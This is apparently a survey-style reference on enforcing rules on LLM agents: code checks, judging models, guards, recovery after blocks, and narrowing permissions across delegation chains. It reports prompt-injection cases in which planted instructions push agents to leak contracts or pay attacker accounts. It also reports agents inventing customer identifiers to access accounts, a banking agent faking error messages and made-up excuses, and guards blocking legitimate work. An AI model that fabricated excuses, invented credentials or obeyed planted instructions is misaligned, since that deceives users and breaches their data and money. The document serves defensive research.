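This test was favourable because the same team wrote the cases, the record and the rules, and the record contained every fact the rules needed. In a separate test, Wu and Gong deleted entries from the record at random. Detection fell from 100% with the full record to an average of 87% with nine-tenths of the entries and 52% with half. A real company may therefore find it harder to keep the record complete than to write the rules.

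### Which rules can code settle?

Someone has to decide which rules to check with code and which to give to a judging model. A company might leave this decision to a model too, especially if it must follow thousands of regulations. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can make this decision. Code can check a rule such as "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", but "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement.

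Rhodes asked four models whether code could settle each of 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent. According to the rule set's own grading labels, code could settle 49 and the other 24 needed judgement. GPT-4o wrongly assigned 71% of those 24 to code, Claude Sonnet 62%, Llama 3.1 46% and Claude Opus 29%. All four models agreed that code could settle 41 of the 73 conditions, and they were wrong about 7 of those.

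Using code alone to check a rule that depends on the conversation is dangerous because the agent can pass the check without anyone having assessed whether it complied. For example, one of the agent's rules forbids it to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to "true" without explicit consent. The field's name suggests that code could check the rule by looking up the value, but the agent writes that value itself, so the lookup would only show what the agent claimed.

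Rhodes acknowledges that the sample is small. All 73 conditions come from one agent, and with only 24 that need judgement, the 95% intervals are about 35 points wide. Twenty of the 24 are labelled as needing both code and judgement. If those count as settled by code, only four remain, too few for a meaningful rate. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old, and the one reasoning model that Rhodes added later was small, so the study can't show how well the best current models would do.

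The direction of the error also varies. On text from financial and AI regulations, GPT-4o almost never assigned a judgement to code, but it sent a judge 74% of the conditions that code could settle. On 53 whole rules from a financial regulator, labelled by a person, all four models erred mainly in this cautious direction. Rhodes concludes that no model is reliably the cautious one.

Rhodes proposes testing the code that checks a condition instead of relying on the condition's label. A model writes the code, and the system accepts it only if the code reads fields that the agent can't write, responds when those fields change, and gives the same result when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's rules, this method accepted 20 conditions, of which 3 needed judgement. This 15% error rate is hardly better than the 17% from asking all four models, and the method sent far more conditions to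 a judge. Rhodes reports that it missed his target.

A company with a few dozen rules can avoid much of this problem by having people sort them in advance, as Kang and colleagues did with the airline policy.

### Dividing the rules between code, models and people

This evidence suggests that the place where the deciding fact is found should determine who checks the rule:

| Rule | Deciding fact | Checker |
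|---|---|---|
| No change of cabin after a flight has been flown | Reservation record | Code |
| The gift card must cover the fare | Account balance | Code |
| The customer must agree after seeing the details | Conversation | Judging model, or code if there is a confirmation button |
| The agent may delete only what the user asked it to delete | User's request | Judging model |
| Only certain staff may see a document | Document's label, or its owner's knowledge | Code if there is a label, otherwise a person |

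A single rule may need more than one checker. The airline allows a cancellation if the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. Code can check the first three conditions. A judging model can compare the customer's stated reason with the insurance terms, but it can't determine whether the customer is lying, so a doubtful claim should go to a person.

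The judging model should be able to add denials but not overrule those made by code. A mistaken or manipulated verdict then can't authorise a call that code forbids, but it can still let through a violation of a rule that code doesn't check, or block permitted work. Kang and colleagues say PolicyGuard could be combined with fixed checks and human review, but they didn't test the combination.

People who favour enforcement in code can object that this gives the judging model too much to do. A confirmation button is more reliable than a model that interprets "go ahead", and LeanGuard's tests already used a simulated confirmation screen. Where a company can redesign the conversation to use a button, it probably should. But it can't put a button on every request, and a button wouldn't reveal that an agent is deleting files because of a planted instruction.

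The judging model may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both are the same model. The guardrails in *OSGuard* seemed to share their agents' blind spots. Rhodes found a related problem when he accepted code because it agreed with a reference judge. Greater agreement did not make it more likely that code could determine whether the condition was met. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

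Human review has limits as well. Wu and Gong warn that people who receive many requests for confirmation start to approve them without thinking, and that users often don't know which files are restricted. In the onboarding example, the employee who asked the agent to share the folder would probably approve the transfer. The request should go to the human resources department, which knows who may see the sheet.

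## Do guards turn violations into refusals?

A guard can stop a forbidden call, but the person who asked for the work still wants it finished. Sceptics suspect that when a guard stops an agent from breaking a rule, the agent usually fails to finish the task. If so, guards would lower the violation rate without raising joint success, and joint success would drop if they also blocked permitted calls.

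### A verifier that left joint success near zero

The main evidence for this suspicion comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which compares three designs over 2,970 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In the plain design, every tool call runs immediately. Triad adds a planner, which chooses the next step, and a verifier, which can reject a proposed action and send it back with a criticism. Triad-Safety also gives the verifier the policy rules. A single small open model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, fills every role.

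| Model and tasks | Plain: finished | Plain: joint success | Triad-Safety: finished | Triad-Safety: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

These results don't show violations turning into refusals, because the verifier didn't prevent the violations. The agents finished about as many tasks with the verifier as without it, and most of the finished runs still broke a rule.

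That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden retail proposals. The system lets an action through after three rejections in a row, to keep the run from stalling, but this happened in only 28 runs. More likely, the verifier missed the most common violation. More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved identifiers the agent had made up. In one run of the plain design, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 and got into an account. A verifier that reads text can't easily tell where an identifier came from, but code could compare it with what the tools had returned and what the customer had typed.

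The violation counts warrant some caution. A script produced them, and Sah and colleagues cross-checked its labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.

The recovery rates are also easy to misread, because these agents failed at most tasks whether or not the verifier stopped them. Sah and colleagues report that agents recovered from at most about a fifth of interventions in some settings and almost none in others. Among runs with no tool error, 21.3% of those without a rejection succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with one. Both figures include successes that broke a rule.

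How much the verifier reduces task success depends on how many turns the conversation allows. After five turns, the plain GPT-OSS-20B agent had finished 16.0% of the airline tasks and the Triad-Safety version 9.3%. By turn 15, the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%. For this model, the checks mostly delayed success, so a tight turn limit would make the agent fail tasks it could otherwise finish. In a separate retail test, allowing many more turns helped little. GPT-OSS-20B's success rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, then stayed there up to 80, and joint success remained near zero throughout.

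Triad and Triad-Safety also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the plain agent. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the "verifier tax", although some of it comes from the planner.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on specifying and enforcing rules for agents, rates the certainty of the finding "Very Low" because nobody has independently replicated it. The survey also interprets the result as evidence that blocked agents look for ways around the check. The experiment doesn't establish this, because agents without a verifier broke rules in at least as large a share of their finished runs.

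### Recorded calls that can't change course

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a much clearer trade-off. Its system, Policy-First Tooling, checks calls from any software, including ordinary scripts. Sigdel and Baral tested five increasingly strict sets of rules, with 45 runs for each set.

| Rules in force | Unsafe calls blocked | Tasks finished | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
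| None | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Argument types | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Also lists of allowed and denied tools | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Also limits on arguments, calls and costs | 59.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Also approvals and removal of secrets | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The strictest rules raised violation prevention from 0 to 0.681, but task success fell from 0.356 (16 of 45 runs) to 0.067 (3 of 45).

The test used software, without a language model, to replay recorded sequences of tool calls after making some of them unsafe, for instance by pointing a file operation outside the permitted folder. Because the calls were recorded, the test couldn't show whether an agent would respond to a denial by asking for approval or trying another route. The test also simulated timeouts and other faults, so some tasks may have failed because the rules limited retries, even though no forbidden action was involved.

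This is a fair test for a fixed script, which can't change its plan either. For a language-model agent, it shows how much a guard would reduce performance if the agent never recovered from a block.

### How NOMOS turns a written policy into gates

The best contrary evidence comes from *NOMOS*, whose gates check calls in code without a second model. It builds them from a written policy in four steps:

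1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
3. Code checks each candidate against the available tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. Only rules that a majority of the five attempts produced go forward.
4. Code writes out the final rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

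The third step matters most for permitted work. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The code found the deadlock and exempted those two tools. Other candidate rules required the customer's confirmation before a simple lookup, or depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have. Such structural defects appeared in 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates. After the team merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

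A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. In a trial on telecom tasks, the policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The team caught this by replaying the rule over old transcripts from an unguarded agent. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had passed.

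When the finished gate blocks a call, the agent receives an error containing the rule and the policy sentence, and can plan again. The gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user has already agreed.

### Gains on airline tasks, losses on AgentDojo

The team ran an agent built on Gemma 4 26B five times on each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks.

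| Share of airline tasks | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, average attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Finished in all of two attempts | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| Finished in all of three attempts | 23.0% | 37.0% |
| Finished in all of four attempts | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| Finished in all of five attempts | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Joint success, average attempt | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Joint success in all of five attempts | 16.0% | 32.0% |

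The gains in completion for one and five attempts could be due to chance, but those for two, three and four probably aren't. Chance also wouldn't easily explain either gain in joint success.

On retail tasks, completion fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which may be due to chance. Joint success rose from 41.0% to 47.8% if every change needs its own confirmation, but only from 47.1% to 47.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes.

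*NOMOS* attributes the airline gains to blocking calls that would have made the run fail anyway. A forbidden cancellation, for example, leaves the database in the wrong state. Blocking it doesn't make the result any worse and gives the agent a chance to do something else.

Some of the gain may come from refusals, though. Kang and colleagues, who tested PolicyGuard on the same benchmark, counted 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the request, so an agent that changed nothing could pass close to half of them. A second agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, seems to have gained this way. Its joint success rose from 18.4% to 46.8% with the gate, but it made only 28 calls to change anything in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing. For this agent, the gate largely turned violations into refusals, and in those successful runs an unchanged database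 was the right result.

The losses occurred on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in what they read. The gate reduced attack success to between 0% and 3.6%, depending on the group of tasks, but it also cut success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points.

The main cause was a rule that lets the agent pay, message or otherwise act on only those targets that the user has named. The rule stops an agent from sending money to an account number planted by an attacker. But if the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the correct account number appears only in that file, and the gate can't distinguish it from a planted one. On the banking tasks, where the rule also allows payments to anyone in the transaction history, the loss was only 8.3 points. On the Slack messaging tasks, a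 stricter version of the rule stopped all 15 attacks, out of 105, that had still been succeeding, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

AgentDojo has no written policy, so *NOMOS* wrote one for each group of tasks. A less restrictive policy would have let the agent complete more legitimate tasks, but it might also have let more attacks through. Having a model write new rules for each request doesn't avoid this trade-off. Progent, a rival guard, works this way, and when *NOMOS* tested it on the banking tasks, it let 5.6% of attacks succeed and reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 79.2% to 62.5%.

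Both sets of results fit the explanation that a gate helps when the violation would have spoiled the task anyway, and hurts when legitimate work looks like a violation.

### A balance of gains and losses

A simple balance puts these effects together. It is this reference's own simplification, not a published result:

Joint success with a guard = J₀ + rV − F

- J₀ is joint success without the guard.
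- V is the share of unguarded runs with at least one violation.
- r is the share of blocked runs that recover and finish within the rules.
- F is the share of all runs that would have been clean successes but fail because of a false block.

The agent in the earlier 100-task example had 58 clean successes and 25 runs with a violation. Suppose it recovers in 60% of the blocked runs, and false blocks ruin 8 clean successes:

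0.58 + 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.65

The guard raises joint success by 7 points. If the agent never recovers, the guard lowers joint success by 8 points, to 0.50. The break-even recovery rate is F / V, or 32% in this example.

The balance assumes that the guard catches every violation and does not otherwise change the agent's behaviour. Sah and colleagues' verifier clearly misses some violations. The second assumption would fail if the agent became less careful because it knew about the guard, or if a denial message helped it with an unrelated part of the task. Where the correct result is to change nothing, an agent that stops after a block counts as having recovered.

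The same reasoning shows why studies of guards can seem to disagree. Let U be the share of unguarded runs that finish the task but break a rule. Completion without the guard is J₀ + U. With a perfect guard, every finished run is clean, so completion and joint success are the same. The guard therefore changes completion by

rV − F − U

In the example, U is 0.22, so the guard lowers completion from 80% to 65% while raising joint success from 58% to 65%. Whether the guard appears to help or harm therefore depends on which measure is used.

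This also explains why the *NOMOS* gate could raise completion on airline tasks. Only 17 of the 250 unguarded runs, about 7%, had finished despite a violation, so blocking violations could prevent few completions. The share was 11% in retail.

### How often agents attempt violations

A guard can add at most V to joint success, even if the agent recovers from every block. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a gate based on τ²-bench's airline policy with two agents. Success rose from 39% to 54% for the agent built on a 235-billion-parameter model. It did not change for the agent built on a 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely broke the policy, so the gate had little to block.

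Other results agree, although the models and rules differ. On airline tasks, Hong and colleagues' guards helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5, which broke enforceable rules less often. LeanGuard had even less room to help because unguarded agents rarely made known forbidden changes, and it did not raise overall completion.

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents on simulated projects, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. The agent had to perform each step only when asked, in the right order, and only once unless the user ordered a repeat. The researchers varied how the agent found out which steps were done. The table gives the share of projects that the 235-billion-parameter model completed without a mistake.

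| What the agent had | Projects without a mistake |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 38% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% |
| A direct instruction each turn | 84% |
| The instruction and a gate | 98% |

In one run, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent, which had the checklist, noted that the step was "already marked DONE" but repeated it anyway.

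When the model could reason before each turn, the difference between the last two set-ups was no longer clear. The balance predicts this, because a gate helps less when an agent makes fewer forbidden attempts. A gate also can't make an agent take a step it has left out, and missing tool calls were the most common fault in *CRM-Agent-Bench*.

### What agents do after a block

The recovery rate depends partly on whether the guard lets the agent continue. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares two responses to a violation on artificial tasks where the agent must call arithmetic tools in a set order. Block-and-warn blocks the call and explains the problem. Soft-block also ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

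Each run's score was the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Averaged over seven models, the score was 0.76 without enforcement, 0.85 with warnings and 0.75 when the system could end the run. Six of the seven models scored higher with warnings alone than with termination, and three scored lower with termination than without enforcement.

This score measures compliance, not joint success. A terminated run misses any rules that require later steps, which explains some of the difference. The warning setting is weaker than a real guard because it lets a call through if the agent repeats it exactly. Agents rarely repeated a call, which suggests that most of them responded to the warning.

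Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a run partway through a procedure can itself do harm. For example, the guard may block a customer's new booking after the agent has already cancelled their old flight.

Recovery also varies with the task. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built guards from agents' past failures in simulated environments. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, an agent may have to select the thermometer before the object it will measure. Selecting the object first can end the attempt. Agents broke such rules in 70% of runs, and putting the rules in the prompt made no difference. Guards reduced violations to zero and raised the average task score by 10 points, in another case where the violation would have spoiled the task.

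After each block, the agent received the exact rule and had two more tries. Agents chose a permitted action 88% of the time on WebShop, a simulated online shop, but only 35% of the time in ScienceWorld. The overall score still rose in ScienceWorld, presumably because a blocked agent avoided ending the attempt.

The available recovery rates cover nearly the whole range from failure to success, but they don't measure the same thing:

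| Study | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, with hints | The agent later carries out the denied action within the rules | 9% |
| Sah and colleagues | The run succeeds after a rejection, even if it breaks a rule | 19% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ScienceWorld | The agent chooses a permitted action within two tries | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues, WebShop | The agent chooses a permitted action within two tries | 88% |
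| Abdullah X's delegation experiment | The agent finishes the task within the rules | 86% (44 of 51 runs) |

Only the last of these matches r in the balance. The LeanGuard figure is too low for this purpose because some denied actions had no permitted version, and an agent could still finish by another route. The ScienceWorld and WebShop figures may be too high, since choosing one permitted action doesn't finish the task. A weak agent's recovery rate is also limited by its ability, since an agent that finishes only a fifth of tasks without any blocks is unlikely to finish a much larger share after one.

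### Permitted work lost to false blocks

F depends on both the rules and the tasks. On τ²-bench, the *NOMOS* rules closely matched a separate handwritten set. In a replay of the unguarded airline runs, the compiled rules would have blocked 228 calls, and the handwritten rules would have blocked all of them too. In retail, the two sets agreed on 153 of 159 blocks. AgentDojo shows that the same method can block far more legitimate work when tasks depend on names or account numbers that the agent finds by reading.

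Adding rules can raise F even if each one looks reasonable. Zhao and colleagues combined rules that had already passed their tests, up to roughly 33 at once. With only a task's own rules in force, the guard blocked 35% of actions. The share rose to 45% for large sets of compatible rules and to 51% when the rules applied to overlapping situations. In 37% of the runs with overlapping rules, the guard blocked more than half of the actions.

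These figures count all blocks, including correct ones, so they don't measure F directly. The direction is still worrying because wrongful blocks can accumulate as rules are added. If each of 33 rules wrongly stopped 1% of clean runs, independently of the others, together they would stop 28% of clean runs.

Poorly fitted rules can do much more damage than that. Zhao and colleagues tested two earlier guards, AgentSpec and OntoGuard, on simulated household tasks. An agent without a guard completed 85% of the tasks, compared with 34% with AgentSpec and 30% with OntoGuard. Zhao and colleagues set up these rival systems themselves, and the systems' developers might have got better results.

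A company can estimate how often a guard will block harmfully before switching it on by replaying its rules over old runs. *NOMOS* tested rules this way in ScienceWorld, and the rate of harmful blocking on new runs was 6.5% for rules that passed and 23.1% for rules that failed. However, the old transcripts don't show how the agent would have responded to a block.

False blocks also increase when the guard has to make a difficult judgement. Zhang, Kweon and Han ran their gates on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise a cue to act from ordinary conversation. A model decided whether a message contained the cue, and the gate enforced that decision. The 35-billion-parameter agent did worse with this gate than with the conversation alone.

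### Blocks, refusals and invented excuses

A blocked agent may finish by another route, stop and explain why, or tell the user something false. A run that ends unfinished and without a violation can therefore involve any of the following, sometimes in combination:

| Event | What happens | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Guard block | The agent proposes a call and the guard denies it | Whatever the agent says next |
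| Agent refusal | The agent decides not to start or continue | That the agent won't do the task |
| Invented excuse | The agent claims an obstacle that doesn't exist | A false reason |

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, studies excuses that agents invent. The work began after a banking agent built on GPT-4o responded to a user's threat by printing fake error messages, as if the software had crashed. The agent resumed normal behavior only after the user stopped pressing and offered to continue with a one-time password.

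In their experiments, fixed rules prevented a GPT-4o agent from doing what a customer asked, while another model played the increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then ruled out honest responses one at a time, until no honest answer could satisfy every rule. For example, they forbade the agent to step out of its role as a bank employee, blame company policy or take back an earlier claim.

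While the agent still had other options, some of them also bad, it invented no technical faults in 360 turns, but it leaked data 62 times. When most or all of the honest options were unavailable, it made up excuses in 6 of 8 long sessions. In those 6 sessions, it did so in 1 to 30 of the 60 turns. In one case, it blamed a slow transfer to a "billing module" that its instructions never mentioned.

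This is a narrow test of one older model. The set-up encouraged the behaviour, since instructions added at earlier stages allowed "plausible explanations" and hinted at inventing obstacles. At the highest pressure, the agent's simulated screen showed fragments of error messages, and the agent completed them. The experiments show that an agent can behave this way when its rules conflict, but they do not measure how often deployed agents do so.

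Among five banking roles, only the compliance officer avoided invented excuses at the lower of the two pressure levels that the researchers tested for every role. That agent could still say that it was not authorised to comment. This suggests a simple remedy: a company could give every agent a similar truthful sentence that no other rule forbids. Such a sentence may matter more when a guard returns only a failure notice, as Millstone and colleagues' boundary does, because the agent then has no true explanation to give.

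Joint success gives all these unfinished runs the same score, and so does the zero-violation rate unless it also covers false statements. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest having a second model compare the agent's claims with the actual state of the system. A guard's log makes part of this check simple. If the agent tells a customer that the billing system timed out, but the log shows only a denied call, the explanation was false.

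## How permission passes from one agent to another

When an agent can't do something itself, the permitted alternative is often to hand the work to someone who can. In the Alpha story, every run that finishes the job without a violation ends with the agent giving the file to a specialist.

Limits also get lost in handovers. The first agent passes on the file and access to some tools, but the conditions may exist only in its own instructions. If so, the helper can't follow the rule about firm Beta because it has never seen it.

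*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) gives the example of an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job and assigns the parts. A user asks the orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and it gives the formatting to a helper. The contract contains a planted instruction to first send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address. If the helper has a tool that can reach that address, it can leak the text. If the helper can appoint helpers of its own, it can give one of them more access than it has itself. If the user cancels the task but the helper's access stays live, the helper can keep working on it.

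### What a grant may contain

DelegateGuard is an external guard that keeps a record of each agent's permission, called a grant. A grant names its holder and sets five limits: the purpose, the labels of the data the holder may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and the remaining depth, which is how many more times the permission may be passed on. An agent may create a grant for a helper only if

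- the helper's purpose is the same as its own or part of it;
- labels(helper) ⊆ labels(agent);
- operations(helper) ⊆ operations(agent);
- destinations(helper) ⊆ destinations(agent);
- depth(helper) < depth(agent).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The first four limits may stay the same or narrow, but the depth must fall with each delegation. An agent can't delegate if its depth is zero or its own grant has been revoked.

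For the contract, the grants might look like this. The depths are added for illustration.

| Limit | Orchestrator's grant | Helper's grant | Rejected grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary | Format the summary |
| Data labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit | Transform, transmit |
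| Destinations | Reply to the user, internal systems | Reply to the user | Reply to the user, outside web address |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last grant fails because the outside address isn't among the orchestrator's own destinations. DelegateGuard rejects the grant when the orchestrator requests it, before the helper starts work. The result is the same whether the orchestrator obeyed the planted clause or made a mistake.

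A helper with the valid grant may still read the clause and try to send the text out. DelegateGuard checks every action against the grant and denies this one. If the user cancels the task, DelegateGuard revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant that came from it. A helper waiting in a queue then has no permission when its turn comes.

### What attenuation stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks on five office workflows and tested them on two small models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 attacks and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44, but DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. As with LeanGuard, this result follows from the design, because each attack needed something outside the grant.

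The grants stop some actions that a simple list of allowed destinations would permit. In a set of 26 attacks, the list and DelegateGuard each let 3 leaks through. But DelegateGuard stopped all five actions that agents tried after the user had cancelled the task and all five that sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, whereas the list allowed all ten.

In longer conversations with the Qwen model, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and the agents completed all the legitimate tasks. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the helper's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. DelegateGuard doesn't check message content, so it treats a comment containing a secret the same as a harmless one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any guard that ignores content and volume has this weakness wherever outsiders can see a permitted destination. A filter that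 read the outgoing text let nothing leak in the set of 26 attacks but blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

Attenuation also can't correct a first grant that is too broad. When the researchers added one outside address to the orchestrator's grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

### Tools shrink and approvals accumulate

In DelegateGuard, the agent proposes a grant for its helper and the guard checks it. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, calculate the helper's permission from the rules for both agents. Let Tᵢ be the tools that agent i may use, and let Hᵢ be true if its rules require human approval for the proposed action. For a chain of agents from 0 to k,

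T(chain) = T₀ ∩ T₁ ∩ … ∩ Tₖ

H(chain) = H₀ ∨ H₁ ∨ … ∨ Hₖ

The symbol ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common, and ∨ means "or". Suppose an audit agent passes work to a specialist, which passes part of it to a filing agent:

| Agent | Tools | Approval required for |
|---|---|---|
| Audit agent | Read invoices, query records, report exceptions | Nothing |
| Specialist | Query records, report exceptions, email suppliers | Reporting exceptions |
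| Filing agent | Query records, report exceptions, delete records | Nothing |
| Whole chain | Query records, report exceptions | Reporting exceptions |

The filing agent can normally delete records, but it can't for this job because the other two agents can't. It also needs approval to report an exception, although its own rules don't require it. The job's permissions are the intersection of all three agents' permissions, so they are never broader than any one agent's. Approval is required if any agent's rules require it, so an agent can't avoid an approval by passing the job to another agent with looser rules.

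Budgets need an extra rule when a caller starts several helpers at once. Each helper may spend no more than its caller has left, but under that rule alone, a caller with $100 could give two helpers a limit of $100 each. Tripathi and colleagues therefore require the amounts reserved for all the helpers, plus whatever the caller keeps, to total no more than $100.

Prohibited combinations of actions also accumulate as permission passes down the chain. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) considers an agent that may read confidential documents and may send outside email, but must not do both in one session. If one helper reads and another sends, neither helper's own history contains both actions. Muruaga's guard therefore keeps a single history for the whole session and passes every prohibited pair down to each helper.

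Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, so that the test of the guard would not depend on whether an attack could mislead a model. The guard cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. It also lowered the success rate on the tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Like other guards made of code, these depend on correct facts. Tripathi and colleagues report that in their evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of events that broke a rule, and agents finished 86.9% of the tasks. They trace the remaining failures to wrong facts, such as a misclassified document.

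### Authority to perform and authority to cause

The intersection rule prevents an agent from delegating a task that it lacks the tools to do itself. Suppose a shopping agent has no tool for moving money and asks a payment service to pay for an order. The two have no payment tool in common, so the rule blocks the payment. The company could give the shopping agent the payment tool as well, but attenuation is supposed to make such broad access unnecessary.

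A customer can order a payment without having access to the bank's systems. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, explains this by separating the authority to perform an action from the authority to cause it. The permission at the start of a chain covers everything the requester may cause, whoever carries it out. The payment service may move the money because the customer was entitled to cause that payment.

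The distinction also identifies the confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who has no right to the result. In the classic case, a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the file.

| Action | Was the requester entitled to cause it? | Result |
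|---|---|---|
| The compiler updates its own statistics | Not relevant, since the compiler acts for itself | Allowed |
| The payment service pays for the customer's order | Yes | Allowed |
| The compiler overwrites the billing file that the user named | No | Denied |

Attenuation still applies, but to effects instead of tools. A customer's permission might be "pay this shop $40". The payment service translates it into its own terms, such as a $40 debit from the customer's account and a $40 credit to the shop's. It may not debit $400 or pay someone else, even though its own access would allow both. If Cᵢ is the permission at step i and τ is the translation, the rule is

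Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ τ(Cᵢ)

Each step also needs proof that it continues the request that came before it. Otherwise the service could use one customer's permission to carry out another customer's request.

Gallo's paper is theoretical, and it leaves two hard problems to whoever builds such a system. The first is making sure the translation is correct. If "pay this shop $40" becomes "debit this account" with no amount, the chain can satisfy the rule and still take money the customer never agreed to pay. The second is recognising which actions a request has caused. A manipulated service could treat the customer's request as one of its own internal tasks and carry it out under its own authority.

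### Kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish several kinds of delegation by the limits they carry:

| Kind | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | An assistant uses all of a manager's access |
| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources | It may edit proposals but not budgets |
| Conditional | Permission while a condition holds | It may read email only on the company network |
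| Depth-limited | Permission that it may pass on a fixed number of times | It may appoint a helper, but the helper may not appoint another |
| Group | Permission once enough people have agreed | Two of three directors must approve |

A time limit is a form of conditional delegation, and one grant can combine several of these limits. The contract helper's grant, for instance, is both scoped and depth-limited. Full delegation is the simplest to set up and the most dangerous, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can use every permission the delegator has.

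Ibrahim and Li check the limits each time an agent asks for access. In their example, Bob gives an agent permission for one hour, and the agent works in a session assigned to the engineering department. The agent may open a folder only if the folder belongs to that department and the permission leads back to someone who may view it. The agent loses access when the hour ends. It also loses access if Bob does, because the permission no longer leads back to anyone who may view the folder.

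### What login and token schemes leave out

Many developers base delegation between agents on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token, which is a credential that lists the permitted kinds of access, called scopes. Tokens are useful for agents, but they establish less than a chain of agents needs:

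| Scheme | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth token | The user agreed to these kinds of access | Whether this call belongs to the task the user requested |
| OAuth token exchange | Who is acting for whom along the chain | Whether the permission narrowed at each step |
| Token tied to a key | The rightful holder is using it | Whether the holder is using it for the right request |
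| Macaroon, a token to which holders can add restrictions | The permission has only narrowed | Whether the use belongs to the right request, unless a restriction says so |

Muruaga emphasises that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. Token exchange can record that a ticketing agent is acting for a coding agent, which is acting for a developer, and it can limit who may act for whom, but the company has to build the part that reduces the permission at each step. The tokens also don't prohibit combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents are fixed when it is issued, so it can't reflect later changes in the task.

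Permissions that were narrowed correctly at the handover can also become out of date. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) describe a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. If an attacker later takes over A, B and C still have valid credentials. Khan and Syed therefore separate the most an agent may ever do in the chain from what it may do now, which can never exceed that maximum. When the security system reports a problem with A, the guard can restrict C's sensitive actions without affecting unrelated work. They illustrate the design with worked examples but have not yet tested it on running agents.

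### Microsoft's task-scoped permissions

Microsoft announced on 19 October 2026 that it is adding similar limits to its products for companies, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* reports that a feature called Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, for as long as the task requires. The agent can't obtain authority that its user lacks, and actions with a larger impact can require a person's verified approval.

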